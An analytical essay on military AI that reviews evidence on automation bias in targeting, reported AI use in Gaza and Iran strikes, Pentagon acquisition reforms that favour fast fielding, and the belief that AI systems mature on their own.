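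Cadets were thus about half as likely to follow a bad recommendation. They also switched nearly twice as often when the adviser, human or AI, had supposedly been tested extensively, which suggests that they paid attention to evidence of reliability. Military training may explain the difference between cadets and the public, but the experiment cannot show that it does, because the public had answered three years earlier and the cadets were already better at the task, scoring 77% in practice against the public's 52%.

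Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials. That figure looks too high. The cadets' figure is based on 516 trials, about as many as one would expect if the researchers had counted every easier round with AI advice, including rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet's first answer. A cadet who was right, saw the AI agree and kept the answer would then count as having rejected correct advice. This problem does not affect the result on wrong advice.

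Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) report a much bleaker result in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*. They ran a simulated drone mission with 135 people at a university and then 423 online, none of them recruited for military experience. Participants saw eight images in quick succession, each with a symbol marking enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember which symbol it had carried. A robot gave its opinion, and participants then made a final choice and decided whether to fire a missile. The robot's answers were random, though it had told participants that it could be wrong.

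When the robot disagreed, participants reversed their identification in 58% of cases in the first experiment and 67% in the second. Their accuracy fell from 72% to 54% in the first and from 65% to 41% in the second. The researchers had reminded them that mistakes could kill children, so they probably did not defer out of indifference. But participants never learned whether their earlier answers had been correct, so they had little chance to discover that the robot was useless. Holbrook and colleagues say that the task does not resemble real military target identification.

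The closest test of real targeting staff, however, found no automation bias. For *Black Box Warfare* (2026), Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross built a replica of a military targeting system and ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. According to the abstract, reproduced in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), they found strong algorithm aversion, especially when a strike would cause high collateral damage. In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026), Shereshevsky explains that participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than from the software, and that more detailed information closed the gap.

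This is good evidence against the claim that soldiers will always rubber-stamp a machine's recommendations. It is weaker evidence that they catch its mistakes, because the experiment compared two sources of information, not good recommendations with bad ones. An officer who distrusts all software equally will reject sound recommendations along with faulty ones. Participants in an experiment also know they are being studied, and they do not have a long queue of targets waiting.

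### Gaza and Iran

Outsiders know much less about how people have used these systems in war, and the best-known claims vary in quality.

Israel has officially said that an operator must approve any strike on a Gospel target. The widely repeated figures for Lavender, a second Israeli system that searches large databases for suspected combatants, come from the press. In a passage from their paper that a reader quoted on Schneier on Security, Shereshevsky and his co-authors say that Lavender identified more than 37,000 targets in the early weeks of the war, and that many operators reportedly approved its suggestions in as little as 20 seconds. Kahn and colleagues, citing a later Washington Post investigation, think that early reports of decisions within seconds were probably wrong, and that the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence that commanders had agreed to accept.

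If the press figures are right, spending 20 seconds on each of 37,000 names would take about 206 hours. Spending ten minutes on each would take about 6,200 hours, which fifty reviewers could finish in a little over fifteen eight-hour days. Ten minutes may still be too short for a decision to kill someone. But these totals suggest that if approvals were hurried, it was because of choices about staffing and pace, and the software did not make it unavoidable.

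Perry World House goes further and infers from press reports that such systems are linked to strikes that increased civilian harm. Nobody has shown how many people would have died if Israel had fought the same war without them, and Shereshevsky treats this as an open question. His own concern is the number of targets. He imagines a human-led process that finds a hundred lawful targets in a year and an AI system that finds fifty in a day. The law permits attacks on lawful targets but does not require them, and armies used to hold back partly because they could not find or strike everything. An officer who reviews proposals one at a time could approve each correctly without anyone deciding whether the total was too high.

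Reports on the US strikes on Iran in early 2026 raise similar problems. *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, discusses press accounts that American forces used Anthropic's language model Claude inside the Maven Smart System, a Palantir platform that combines data from many sources and supports targeting. RUSI also mentions claims that the US struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and infers that AI made this pace possible. Kahn and colleagues cite a Bloomberg report that Maven brought information to senior commanders in minutes rather than hours or days. These accounts don't show how long anyone spent on a given target, and planners may have prepared many of the targets before the war began.

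The most serious known error was a strike on a school in Minab that killed nearly 200 civilians. RUSI thinks the cause was probably faulty historical data, which it calls a human error, and suspects that cuts to the offices responsible for preventing civilian harm made it more likely. It also infers that AI tools almost certainly played some part in preparing the strike. On 11 March 2026, a group of US senators wrote to Hegseth about the bombing. RUSI found the degree of human oversight in the campaign unclear, so Minab does not yet prove that a reviewer deferred to a machine. It does illustrate the simpler danger that an officer who checks a proposed target against the same outdated record that produced it will find no discrepancy.

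### When a late check catches errors

A late check works best when reviewers can compare the machine's output with evidence that did not come from the machine. This probably explains much of the difference between the West Point and drone experiments. On the easier rounds, cadets could match the aircraft's visible features against a guide, while Holbrook's participants had only their memory of a symbol shown for less than a second. In the first drone experiment, participants who kept their answer when the robot disagreed had rated their initial confidence at 66 out of 100 on average, compared with 49 for those who changed it. Deferring when unsure is sensible if the machine is reliable, but otherwise it removes the check in the cases that need it. Reassuringly, participants were less willing to reclassify a civilian as an enemy than the reverse.

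People may also become worse at catching a machine's mistakes as the machine becomes more accurate. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, who found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. The total number of errors can still fall as the machine improves, but an army should not assume that its reviewers will catch the few that remain. A test with frequent, obvious mistakes will make those reviewers look more vigilant than they will be in service.

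More information on the screen helps only if people can use it to check the software's output. In the Israeli experiments, the extra detail made personnel more willing to act on the software's proposals, which is an improvement if the proposals are sound. Kahn and colleagues cite research in which explanations that were too simple or too demanding increased misplaced trust, while designs that pushed users to verify the output independently worked better. Holbrook and colleagues suggest making people think through a decision before they see the AI's advice. That kind of intervention reduced over-trust in an experiment on planning healthy meals, but it still needs a trial with soldiers.

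Late intervention can also replace a right answer with a wrong one. In 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

Reviewers also need to know what their own commands will do. After the Tornado shootdown in 2003, the US Army kept Patriot launchers on standby so that a person would have to take a deliberate step before firing. According to Americans for Responsible Innovation, the tactical director in the F/A-18 shootdown ordered the launchers to ready status in preparation, and either did not know or had forgotten that this would automatically start an engagement. Better training or a confirmation prompt might have prevented the mistake.

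## The view that systems should be fielded early and improved in service

Supporters of early fielding want armed forces to give soldiers a usable version of a system, collect their complaints and fix it. They start from the observation that a crew is more likely to notice a trap like the Patriot's ready status after months of using the system than by reading its manual. They also argue that if engineers perfect a system before fielding it, it may arrive after the threat has changed.

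Hegseth made the moral case for early fielding when he announced the procurement reform in November 2025. In remarks quoted in MeriTalk's *Hegseth Unveils Overhaul of DOD Acquisition Systems*, he said the department has failed if troops die, or the country loses, because equipment took too long to reach them. Officials may still have an incentive to delay, because they seldom have to explain the deaths that result from holding back a useful system but may face an inquiry if they approve a faulty one.

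The complaint about slowness is well founded. The US Government Accountability Office's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) found that 43 major programmes had taken an average of 11 years to deliver a first usable capability. The expected average across the portfolio is now just over 12 years. The Air Force spent more than 13 years and $7 billion on a new ground control system for GPS satellites before its acquisition chief recommended cancelling it. Auditors had warned in 2019 that developers were not acting on users' feedback and that unresolved problems were piling up.

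### The January 2026 strategy

On 9 January 2026 Hegseth applied the same reasoning to AI in a memorandum to senior officials and commanders. In this strategy the Department of War (2026) treats military AI as a race in which "speed wins", and sets short deadlines:

- The chief digital and AI office must arrange with vendors to deploy the latest models within 30 days of their public release.
- Users must carry out a first demonstration of each of seven "pace-setting projects" within six months, which meant by 9 July 2026.
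- Anyone who refuses that office's request for data must justify the refusal within seven days.
- A monthly Barrier Removal Board can waive requirements that no statute imposes.

The projects differ greatly in the damage they could do, but GenAI.mil and Agent Network had the same six months. GenAI.mil offers commercial models to three million military and civilian staff. Agent Network develops AI agents, programs that carry out tasks in several steps, for work ranging from campaign planning to executing a "kill chain", the sequence from finding a target to striking it.

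Hegseth wants operators to try new tools in the field, report back within days and receive updates faster than an enemy can adapt. Future funding will depend mainly on how much people use a system and how it affects their missions. The AI office also had 30 days to define measures of deployment speed and then reports on them at least monthly, according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*. A measure of mission impact could include mistakes, but the memorandum, which sets targets for speed, sets none for errors.

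Hegseth also wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He did not define alignment, which AI researchers use to mean that a system pursues the goals people intended. If he meant the same, the balance of risks may change over time, because CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, warns that misalignment may get worse as systems become more capable. It also warns that misalignment can arise in training without enemy involvement. The 30-day rule would bring the newest models into service when people have had the least time to study them.

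### How the fast routes work

The November 2025 reform relies on one kind of contract and two "pathways", sets of rules for taking a programme from an identified need to a system in use. The programme for the camera that warns a base of approaching vehicles could use any of the three.

In March 2025 Hegseth made the software pathway the preferred route for all software development. The Pentagon's instruction divides the pathway into two phases, planning and execution. During planning, users and developers write a short statement of needs and agree how much time users will give the project. An official then approves the move to execution. Developers build a minimum viable product, an early version that users can try, and must release something fit for operations within a year of first committing money. They keep releasing improvements, and users judge at least once a year whether the results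 justify the cost. The decision to proceed and the yearly judgement replace Milestones A, B and C as gates, and most technical checking moves into the release cycle. The camera might reach the base in its first year able to detect trucks in daylight, and a later release might add detection at night.

The middle tier of acquisition is for equipment that a programme can prototype or field within five years. On the prototyping path, engineers build a prototype that they can demonstrate in operational conditions and leave with a unit. On the fielding path, the programme buys proven technology and should begin production within six months. An official signs a memorandum to start the work, and the usual milestones do not apply while the work continues. A prototype that needs more development may then join the ordinary process, so Milestone B comes years later, after engineers have settled much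 of the design.

The reform further reduces oversight on this route. The Department of War plans to delegate approvals to the lowest permissible level and replace standing advisory boards with a database that flags worrying costs, schedules or performance. A board will meet only when a problem needs management's attention. That could work well for a late engine, but a gap in the camera's training images may not affect the cost, schedule or performance data until the camera misses a vehicle.

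Buyers can use a prototype agreement, a contract officially called an "other transaction", on either pathway. It frees them from most procurement regulations, which helps to attract companies that do not usually sell to armed forces. The Pentagon describes a problem, companies demonstrate solutions, and a successful company can receive a production contract, often without a second competition. The reform also replaces the "analysis of alternatives", a long comparison of options before a programme starts, with experiments and demonstrations. The pathway's own gates still apply, but officials may all rely on one successful demonstration when they choose the supplier, judge that the technology is ready and decide to produce it.

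Across all routes, the department wants fewer and smaller gate reviews and less central oversight of testing. A draft memorandum obtained by Breaking Defense (2025) would require every review to "justify its existence" by showing how it speeds up delivery. This test is poorly suited to safety reviews, because their most valuable result may be to stop a delivery. A review could pass by showing that it prevents expensive rework, but only if someone counts the failures it averted.

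Carahsoft's *Transforming the Defense Acquisition System into the Warfighting Acquisition System* (2025), a technology vendor's summary of the final memorandum, states that portfolio executives may waive technical standards and certifications unless statute or safety requires them. The scope of this power depends largely on what counts as safety. An executive might regard a standard for documenting training data as paperwork, although testers need those documents to learn where the camera could fail.

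Under a Pentagon directive, senior officials review autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding, regardless of the pathway. Shanahan, a retired US Air Force lieutenant general, points to this directive in *The Need for A Lifecycle Approach to AI-Enhanced Autonomy*, published in September 2025, before both the reform and the AI strategy.

### Results in the United States and Ukraine

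The American record on the middle tier is poor. Between 2018 and 2025, 18 of the 40 programmes that GAO examined entered it with immature technology. Seven of eight such programmes still on the route have technology that needs more work. The programme to fit new engines to the B-52 bomber began on this route and is expected to deliver a first capability 14 years after it started. GAO sees growing evidence that the route does not deliver usable equipment faster. The F-15EX fighter did reach full production within five years, but its critical technologies were mature when it entered.

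These were among the Pentagon's most expensive programmes, many of them for missiles, satellites and vehicles, and GAO left programmes on the software pathway out of its review. The findings therefore provide little evidence about an AI tool that developers can update every week. They also do not show that revising systems in the field fails, because many of the programmes never tried it. Of 23 middle-tier programmes, 14 did not intend to develop a minimum viable product. In a wider group of 48, nearly all collected users' feedback, but only 13 had or planned a formal agreement to keep users involved during development.

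Cutting a system's capabilities also does not necessarily make it an early version of a better one. When the cost of a new B-52 radar rose, the Air Force dropped five of the radar's 25 planned capabilities and called the remainder a minimum viable product. GAO rejected the label because the Air Force had fixed the requirements in advance and cut some of them only after awarding the contract. The bomber's crews would get less than planned and would have had no early versions to learn from.

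The war in Ukraine provides better evidence for rapid revision. Daniel Patt of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, told Congress in March 2024 that the satellite-guided Excalibur artillery shell was about 70% effective when Ukraine first used it, but only 6% effective six weeks later because Russia had adapted its jamming. The shell does not learn from data, but an enemy can also adapt to systems that do. A test result can be out of date before an annual review if the enemy adapts in weeks.

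Ukrainian drone makers responded to jamming with software that keeps a drone on its target after the pilot loses the radio link. In a 2025 report for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, Kateryna Bondar wrote that such guidance raised the share of successful strikes from 10–20% to about 70–80%. Developers use small models trained on small datasets, partly so that they can retrain them quickly. The success rates are wartime estimates, not results of a controlled trial. Pilots may also save the better drones for easier or more valuable targets, although it is hard to attribute so large a gain to that alone.

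Conditions in Ukraine suit early fielding and improvement in service unusually well. A drone pilot often learns within minutes whether the drone hit its target, can describe a failure to the manufacturer, and loses only a cheap machine after a miss. Ukraine is also fighting for survival, so waiting does immediate harm. An army at peace has more time to test but far fewer real engagements to learn from.

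### Whether rivals are moving faster

Supporters of faster fielding also argue that the United States has no choice. Shanahan writes that China and Russia are committed to accelerating their work on autonomous systems, including lethal ones. According to the commentary *Unleashing the Warfighting Acquisition System*, adversaries are mass-producing ships, aircraft and munitions, while American commanders depend on 30-year-old equipment, often with less than half of it ready for use.

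A rival's commitment to military AI and its factory output do not show how well its AI works. *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024), by Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, reviews dozens of Chinese-language journal articles on military AI. In them, Chinese defence experts worried about shortages of useful military data, inadequate testing and whether people could trust the systems. Experts may exaggerate problems to win research money, and China may have solved some of them since. But the articles are evidence against the idea that rivals have avoided the difficulties that slow American programmes.

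Hegseth's own strategy describes an American lead, and operational data from two decades of combat that no other military can replicate. This weakens the claim that the United States has no time for another month of testing, though it does not defeat the argument for urgency, because a country can lose its lead. A rival's speed is also a poor guide to the right amount of testing, because an army gains nothing by being first to field a system that its enemy can easily deceive.

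### Who sets the acceptable risk

Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) argue in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* that talk of a race leads people to accept more danger without openly deciding to. They compare AI with nuclear power. Chauncey Starr, an engineer who had worked on the atomic bomb, developed early methods of risk analysis during the arms race with the Soviet Union. He proposed an upper limit for nuclear power of about 100 deaths a year per million people, roughly the risk people accept in everyday life. Even during that rivalry, he named a figure that others could debate and engineers could use to assess a design.

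Khlaaf and Myers West think elected representatives and regulators should set such limits, with experts supplying the estimates. They accuse AI companies and some AI safety organisations of taking over that decision and invoking competition with China to loosen the limits. They add that this may harm American security, since commercial models in military systems give an enemy more ways to attack. Their doubts about what AI can do date from April 2025 and are now dated, but their argument about who should set the limits does not depend on those doubts.

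It fits the January strategy only in part. Hegseth, a cabinet member, signed that document, so the judgement that slowness is the greater risk did not come from a company. But he gave no figure for how much unreliability he would accept, which means testers have no standard to apply and Congress has none to dispute.

Khlaaf and Myers West also reject average human performance as a safety standard, because AI fails in different and less predictable ways. An army needs to know both the average performance and the worst plausible failure before it replaces sentries with cameras. A commander choosing between the camera and a tired sentry would reasonably want to know which misses fewer vehicles, but that comparison leaves out failures no group of sentries would share, such as every camera on the border missing the same camouflage pattern on the same night.

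### Which systems can learn by failing

Assaad and Dorsey, writing for Perry World House, object to bringing the commercial habit of "move fast and break things" into military procurement. A company can fix an imperfect app with an update after release, but weapon systems are safety-critical, meaning that a failure can kill people or destroy property, and an update cannot undo that. They agree that testing methods must change for AI, but deny that this is a reason to bypass testing.

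Many advocates of speed would accept much of this. The Space Force's acting acquisition chief describes his approach as "speed with discipline" in Eglin Air Force Base's *DAF puts acquisition on wartime footing*. Shanahan is more specific. He wants faster and more flexible funding, quick purchases of commercial software and a policy of "field to learn", all within a lifecycle that has the same nine stages as the IEEE framework. His firmest rule is "No first use in combat", which means that units should first try advanced AI in training, exercises and war games, where they can discover failures without an enemy exploiting them. The United States usually has time to do this, although Ukraine did not always.

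Safeguards may even save time. According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, an audit published in October 2026, the Pentagon started its responsible AI programme partly to speed adoption, on the theory that people hesitate to use systems they do not trust. The West Point experiment described earlier offers some support for that theory, since cadets followed advice more often when they believed its source had been extensively tested.

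The remaining dispute is over which systems belong in which category. Learning by failure works when users notice a failure quickly, survive it and can correct the cause before the failure recurs. Software that drafts procurement paperwork usually meets those conditions if someone checks the drafts, but a flight-critical component does not. Officials in charge of the B-52's engines told GAO they were not developing them in successive versions because the aircraft needs all its flight-critical systems to work fully from the start.

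Software that proposes targets resembles office software in that it runs on a screen, developers can update it overnight, and a person may review each proposal. But its errors can be as irreversible as an engine failure and much harder to notice. After a mistaken strike, the operator may see only that the missile hit the intended building. The people harmed inside do not appear in usage figures or send feedback to the developer. Unless investigators find out who they were and report the error, the next version may repeat it.

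## The view that AI matures by itself

People who field a system early usually expect the next version to be better, and some expect it to improve with little effort of their own because "AI is maturing". Few would defend this as a theory of engineering, and it is more often implied by sentences that don't mention the people who develop AI. In *Losing the Loop*, a two-part essay for the US National Defense University, Annett and Giordano (2026) ask how people can stay involved "as AI systems become increasingly autonomous", without mentioning who makes the systems more autonomous.

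Talk of maturing runs together four claims:

- General-purpose models keep improving, whatever any defence ministry does.
- A fielded system changes its own behaviour.
- Autonomy grows by natural progression.
- Reliability comes with time in use.

The evidence for the claim about general-purpose models is strong, but it does not support the other three claims. Using the word "maturing" for all four makes it easy to assume that it does.

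### General models improve outside any defence programme

AI models have improved quickly without depending on a military requirement. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures their progress by a "time horizon", the length of task that a model completes with a 50% success rate. Task length is the time a skilled person would need. In March 2025 the longest horizon on METR's mostly software tasks was about an hour. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that horizons now double about every 3.6 months and that public models reach up to 27 hours on a harder set of tasks with checkable answers. Doubling every 3.6 months amounts to about tenfold growth in a year.

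AI also does a growing share of the research that produces better AI. METR spent about eleven weeks examining internal data at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and interviewing its staff. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's findings that capabilities are advancing roughly twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI probably accounts for most of the acceleration. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced an automated "research intern" that can carry out well-defined tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. If models keep taking over the work of improving models, AI is the closest thing to a technology that matures by itself.

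Progress is uneven, however. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found acceleration on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. A computer can check answers in those fields, so developers can train a model on its own graded attempts. Judgement has improved less. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports OpenAI's own figures, in which its agents finished 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours but failed 75% of complex coding tasks concerned with running trained models.

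Many military judgements resemble the tasks on which progress is slower. No computer can check whether the people in a car were civilians, and sometimes nobody ever finds out. An army can therefore infer little from a doubling in coding ability about how fast software that proposes targets will improve.

The time horizon is also easy to misread. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 models. It found that a tenfold increase in task length from three minutes to thirty was much easier for the models than a tenfold increase from thirty minutes to five hours. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared extrapolations from benchmarks with what OpenAI and Google report about their own work. For tasks that models complete 80% of the time, the extrapolated lengths were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41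 times Google's. Some of that gap may come from the choice of tasks, since everyday research is messier than a benchmark.

Even so, models are improving fast and a programme manager cannot stop them, so it is sensible for the manager to treat general progress as a condition to plan around. That progress still depends on choices made inside AI companies. OpenAI writes that people still set research priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy a system. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged the industry to slow down, which would be pointless if nobody could. But companies may be unlikely to slow down even if they can. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that Amodei's own company was then developing models about twice as fast as a year earlier.

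People have to do further work before a better general model improves a military system. They have to find out whether the model was trained on images from the army's thermal cameras, and collect some if it wasn't. They also choose which release to install, connect it to sensors and displays, and decide what it may do without human approval. For example, a camera that warns a base of approaching vehicles keeps its old model until someone replaces it, and an alarm threshold that suited the old model may be wrong for the new one.

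Companies' decisions also limit what a defence buyer can learn about the trend. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

### Systems that change their own behaviour

*Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict* (Annett and Giordano, 2025) describes "iteratively autonomous" systems, which function through "recursive learning, environmental modeling, and probabilistic assessment". Such a system would be most valuable where conditions change faster than engineers can send updates. For example, a camera that adjusts overnight to the first snowfall can keep protecting a base, while one that has to wait for an update may miss vehicles for weeks.

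The claim that AI matures by itself is false of a frozen model, which does not learn in service. When a system does learn in service, a person has turned on learning, chosen the signal it learns from and set limits on how far it may change.

The choice of training signal can determine whether the system gets better or worse. If the camera is trained on its own confident detections as correct examples, it will become more confident about the trucks it already recognises. A truck it missed under a white sheet will enter the data as empty snow, and the camera will learn to ignore the next one. In *Losing the Loop*, Annett and Giordano warn of the same danger on a larger scale. If commanders see the effects of their actions only through the data system that recommended them, the system's outputs may confirm one another even when they don't match conditions on the ground. Annett and Giordano base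 this argument on how such systems work and do not report a case.

Their 2025 essay also usefully corrects the idea of a self-changing system by pointing out that a system may be autonomous in some functions without being autonomous as a whole. They ask developers to name those functions and the limits of each. The same approach works for learning. Engineers could let the camera adapt its correction for light and snow but keep the alarm threshold fixed, so a tester would know which part to watch.

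### Whether autonomy grows by natural progression

In the second part of *Losing the Loop*, Annett and Giordano describe five levels of autonomy. Assistive software collects data and makes recommendations. Advisory software ranks the options. Under supervisory autonomy, the system carries out limited tasks while a person watches, and under conditional autonomy it selects and executes actions within a defined mission. A high-autonomy system directs itself across complex environments. The levels appear to form a progression, and the essay's language can suggest that everyone is moving through it. Annett and Giordano write that AI will go on speeding up warfare: "That trajectory is set".

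There are good reasons to expect militaries to hand more decisions to AI over time. Ukrainian experience suggests that drones hit more often when software can finish the attack after jamming cuts the link. If a model gives sound advice for a year, the officer who checks it starts to look like a cause of delay. A commander who fears that the enemy has removed its own checks will be tempted to do the same. Each step may be small and reasonable, so an army could hand over a decision without any official having proposed it.

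These are reasons why people might keep granting AI more autonomy, but someone still has to grant it. The same model can rank reports in a headquarters or steer an aircraft, depending on what engineers connect it to and what a commander authorises. Armies can also reduce autonomy, as the US Army did when it put its Patriot launchers on standby after the Tornado shootdown.

Annett and Giordano accept much of this argument, although their essays also use the language of natural progression. They want commanders to adjust autonomy to the mission and its risk, with compulsory human checkpoints at set thresholds and logs that auditors can examine. They also write that designers build these systems, commanders authorise them and operators must monitor them.

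The essays may be too confident about one restraint, the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons. They treat it as requiring human involvement in every operational engagement, but its phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" gives officials more discretion than that. The directive may therefore do less to slow the climb than the essays imply.

### Time in use and reliability

Engineers have good reason to associate reliability with experience. In 1964 James Duane, an engineer at General Electric, plotted the failures of several kinds of equipment against their accumulated hours of operation. He found that the average time between failures tended to rise in a regular way, which engineers now write as

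M(t) = k × t^α

Here M is the average time between failures so far, t is the total hours of operation, k is a constant for the equipment and α is the rate of growth. If α is 0.4, a tenfold increase in hours multiplies M by 10^0.4, or about 2.5.

The value of α depends on how well engineers find and remove the causes of failures, although the formula shows M changing only with time. If they fix nothing and the equipment neither wears in nor wears out, α is zero and M stays at its initial value.

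A frozen model's parameters are the same after ten thousand hours of service, though the army may know more about the model by then. If 300 vehicles approach the base and the camera detects them all, the army can be about 95% confident that the camera misses fewer than one in a hundred, provided that later vehicles resemble those 300. To know that the camera detected them all, a person must count the vehicles by some other means, because a missed vehicle triggers no alarm and is not logged.

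The resemblance may not last in war, because an enemy adapts, as Russia did to the Excalibur shell. Discovering a weakness also does not ensure that anyone repairs it. More years of service would only have produced more evidence of the Patriot's identification problem, which officials already understood.

### How engineers measure maturity

When engineers call a technology mature, they mean something narrower, based on what people have demonstrated so far. Assessors use this to place the technology on a scale of technology readiness levels from 1 to 9. *DoD Adopts Standard for Human Readiness Levels* (2025), an announcement from the Pentagon's research and engineering office, traces these levels to NASA in the 1970s and their formal adoption to 1989.

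That scale can leave out the user. The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (2022) describes an Army technology whose developers had neither required that soldiers be able to carry it nor considered users' mental and physical capacities. Heather James, an engineer at the laboratory, helped develop a second scale, which the American National Standards Institute approved in September 2021 as ANSI/HFES 400-2021. Despite its name, HFES's *Human Readiness Level Scale in the System Development Process* (2021) rates the technology's readiness for its intended users, not the users themselves. The Pentagon adopted the standard in August 2025.

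| Level | Technology readiness: what people have shown | Human readiness: what people have shown |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Researchers have observed the basic principles | Researchers have reported the relevant facts about human performance |
| 2 | They have described a concept and possible uses | They have defined concepts and guidelines centred on the user |
| 3 | Experiments support the concept | The project has requirements for human performance and interaction |
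| 4 | Components work together in a laboratory | Designers have compared options through modelling and tests of single tasks |
| 5 | Components work in a relevant environment | People have tried prototypes in simulations of parts of the mission |
| 6 | A prototype works in a relevant environment | The design for users works in a realistic simulation or a real setting |
| 7 | A prototype works in an operational environment | Representative users have tested the design in an operational environment |
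| 8 | The finished system has passed its qualification tests | Representative users have tested the finished system in mission operations, and officials have approved it |
| 9 | The finished system has worked on real missions | People use it successfully across its intended conditions, and someone monitors how they perform |

The Pentagon's announcement recommends that programmes advance on both scales together. An example shows what can happen when they don't.

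Suppose an army plans to watch a large base with 40 warning cameras. Engineers run a prototype there for three months, and the software meets its target for detecting vehicles. Assessors give it technology readiness level 7. During the trial, ten engineers each watched four cameras. Each camera produced about three false alarms an hour, so each engineer dealt with about twelve an hour and found this tolerable.

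In service, one sergeant will watch all 40 cameras and receive 120 false alarms an hour. If each takes 45 seconds to check, the sergeant will need 90 minutes to check one hour's false alarms. The project has a written limit on the operator's workload but has never tested that limit, or any part of the display, with soldiers. Its human readiness level is 3, but an official who sees only the 7 might reasonably think the system is nearly finished.

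The supplier then offers a new model that produces half as many false alarms. Checking alarms now takes 45 minutes of each hour, so one person might keep up. Human readiness stays at 3 until representative users try the new model. Technology readiness may fall, because the three-month trial tested the old model. It may fall again if the army sends the cameras to the Arctic, where nobody has tested them.

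A level is therefore a judgement about the evidence for one version of a system in one use, and assessors can get it wrong. A manager who needs a 7 to get funding may interpret trial results generously. A single number can also hide a weak part in an otherwise strong system, and reaching level 7 doesn't show how long level 8 will take or whether the programme will ever reach it.

### Assumed progress and stories of inevitability

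Wood and colleagues would remove the word "AI" from these debates as far as possible, because it covers software that schedules maintenance, searches faces and steers munitions, and a criticism of one may not apply to another. They quote the analyst Paul Scharre, who compares AI to electricity or the internal combustion engine because it is a general technology with many applications. Their main target is loose criticism of AI, but loose optimism has the same fault. "AI is improving" may be true of coding agents, but a commander can't infer anything from that about the face-recognition system at a checkpoint.

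*The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (2022), by Deborah Raji and colleagues, describes a related habit. People who debate the ethics of a system often assume that it works. The paper collects failures that range from design mistakes to exaggerated sales claims, and includes attempts at tasks that no software could perform, such as detecting criminality from a face. Models have improved a great deal since 2022, and some of the engineering failures may be easier to avoid now, but the impossible tasks are no closer. An official who believes that AI matures by itself goes further and assumes that a product that does not work today will work soon. That may be reasonable for a program that writes code, but waiting will not produce a camera that reads intentions from faces if faces do not reveal them.

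Other critics ask why the expectation of progress is so persuasive. In *AI Aids the Pretense of Military "Precision"*, an essay in Issues in Science and Technology, Lucy Suchman, who studies the relations between people and machines, describes military AI as part of a "sociotechnical imaginary", a shared picture of the future that sustains investment in the present. She adds that neither the Pentagon nor allied armed forces publish the details outsiders would need to judge whether software for predicting threats and choosing targets is valid. As a comparison, she cites an investigation of predictive policing in which fewer than 1% of predictions matched reported crimes. That finding is a reason to doubt software that predicts who will become a threat, but it is much weaker evidence about software that recognises a tank, because that software identifies an object already in the image.

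Csernatoni, Broeders and colleagues (2025) argue in *Myth, Power, and Agency* that storytelling sustains AI's "apparent inevitability" and makes experiments in war seem normal. One of them, Marijn Hoijtink, explains how such a story can persist despite bad results. A successful military experiment supports the technology, while after a failed one the military can point to the lessons learned or to the next experiment. No result would then count as a reason to stop. A programme could avoid this by writing down beforehand which result would end it.

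In Dakota Digital Academy's *Limits to Automated & AI-Controlled Military Systems*, a naval author similarly argues that the pursuit of speed and efficiency through automation has made the country less resilient, and that this loss is "not fated but a choice".

These writers show how a belief in inevitability could protect a programme from criticism, but not that it changed a particular purchase. Their arguments can also go too far. The growth in general models has been measured, and a ministry that dismissed it as a myth would be badly prepared for the next year.

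### How the belief could distort decisions

An official who expects AI to improve without help could make worse decisions in several ways. This claim rests mostly on argument, and the few documented practices that support it may have other causes.

Planners who expect a much better model next year may leave requirements open, because they have little reason to argue now about how many vehicles a camera must detect in rain. There can be good reasons to wait, and the Pentagon's software pathway deliberately starts with a short statement of needs. But if nobody ever sets the number, the camera cannot fail its test. This link between expecting better models and leaving requirements open rests on argument.

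Testers may also put off a difficult trial until the next version. Annett and Giordano expect the pace of adoption and operations to create a "temptation to forego such sustained evaluation". This is plausible because a full trial can take longer than the time between versions. If a new version arrives every three months and a full trial takes four, each version is replaced before its trial ends. A team could respond by testing faster, releasing less often or repeating only the parts of the trial that a change affects. It could also decide that a full trial is pointless and put each version into service in the expectation that the next will be better. This too is an argument about incentives, not an observed case.

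Buying on a vendor's roadmap is at least documented in policy. The 30-day rule in the Pentagon's January 2026 strategy requires officials to prepare to deploy models that do not yet exist and whose properties nobody knows. But the strategy's stated reason is speed, so it does not prove that its drafters think models mature by themselves. GAO's auditors observed programmes that started with immature technology, but most of those were for conventional weapons and vehicles, and optimism about technology is much older than AI. The contract determines what a buyer can hold a vendor to.

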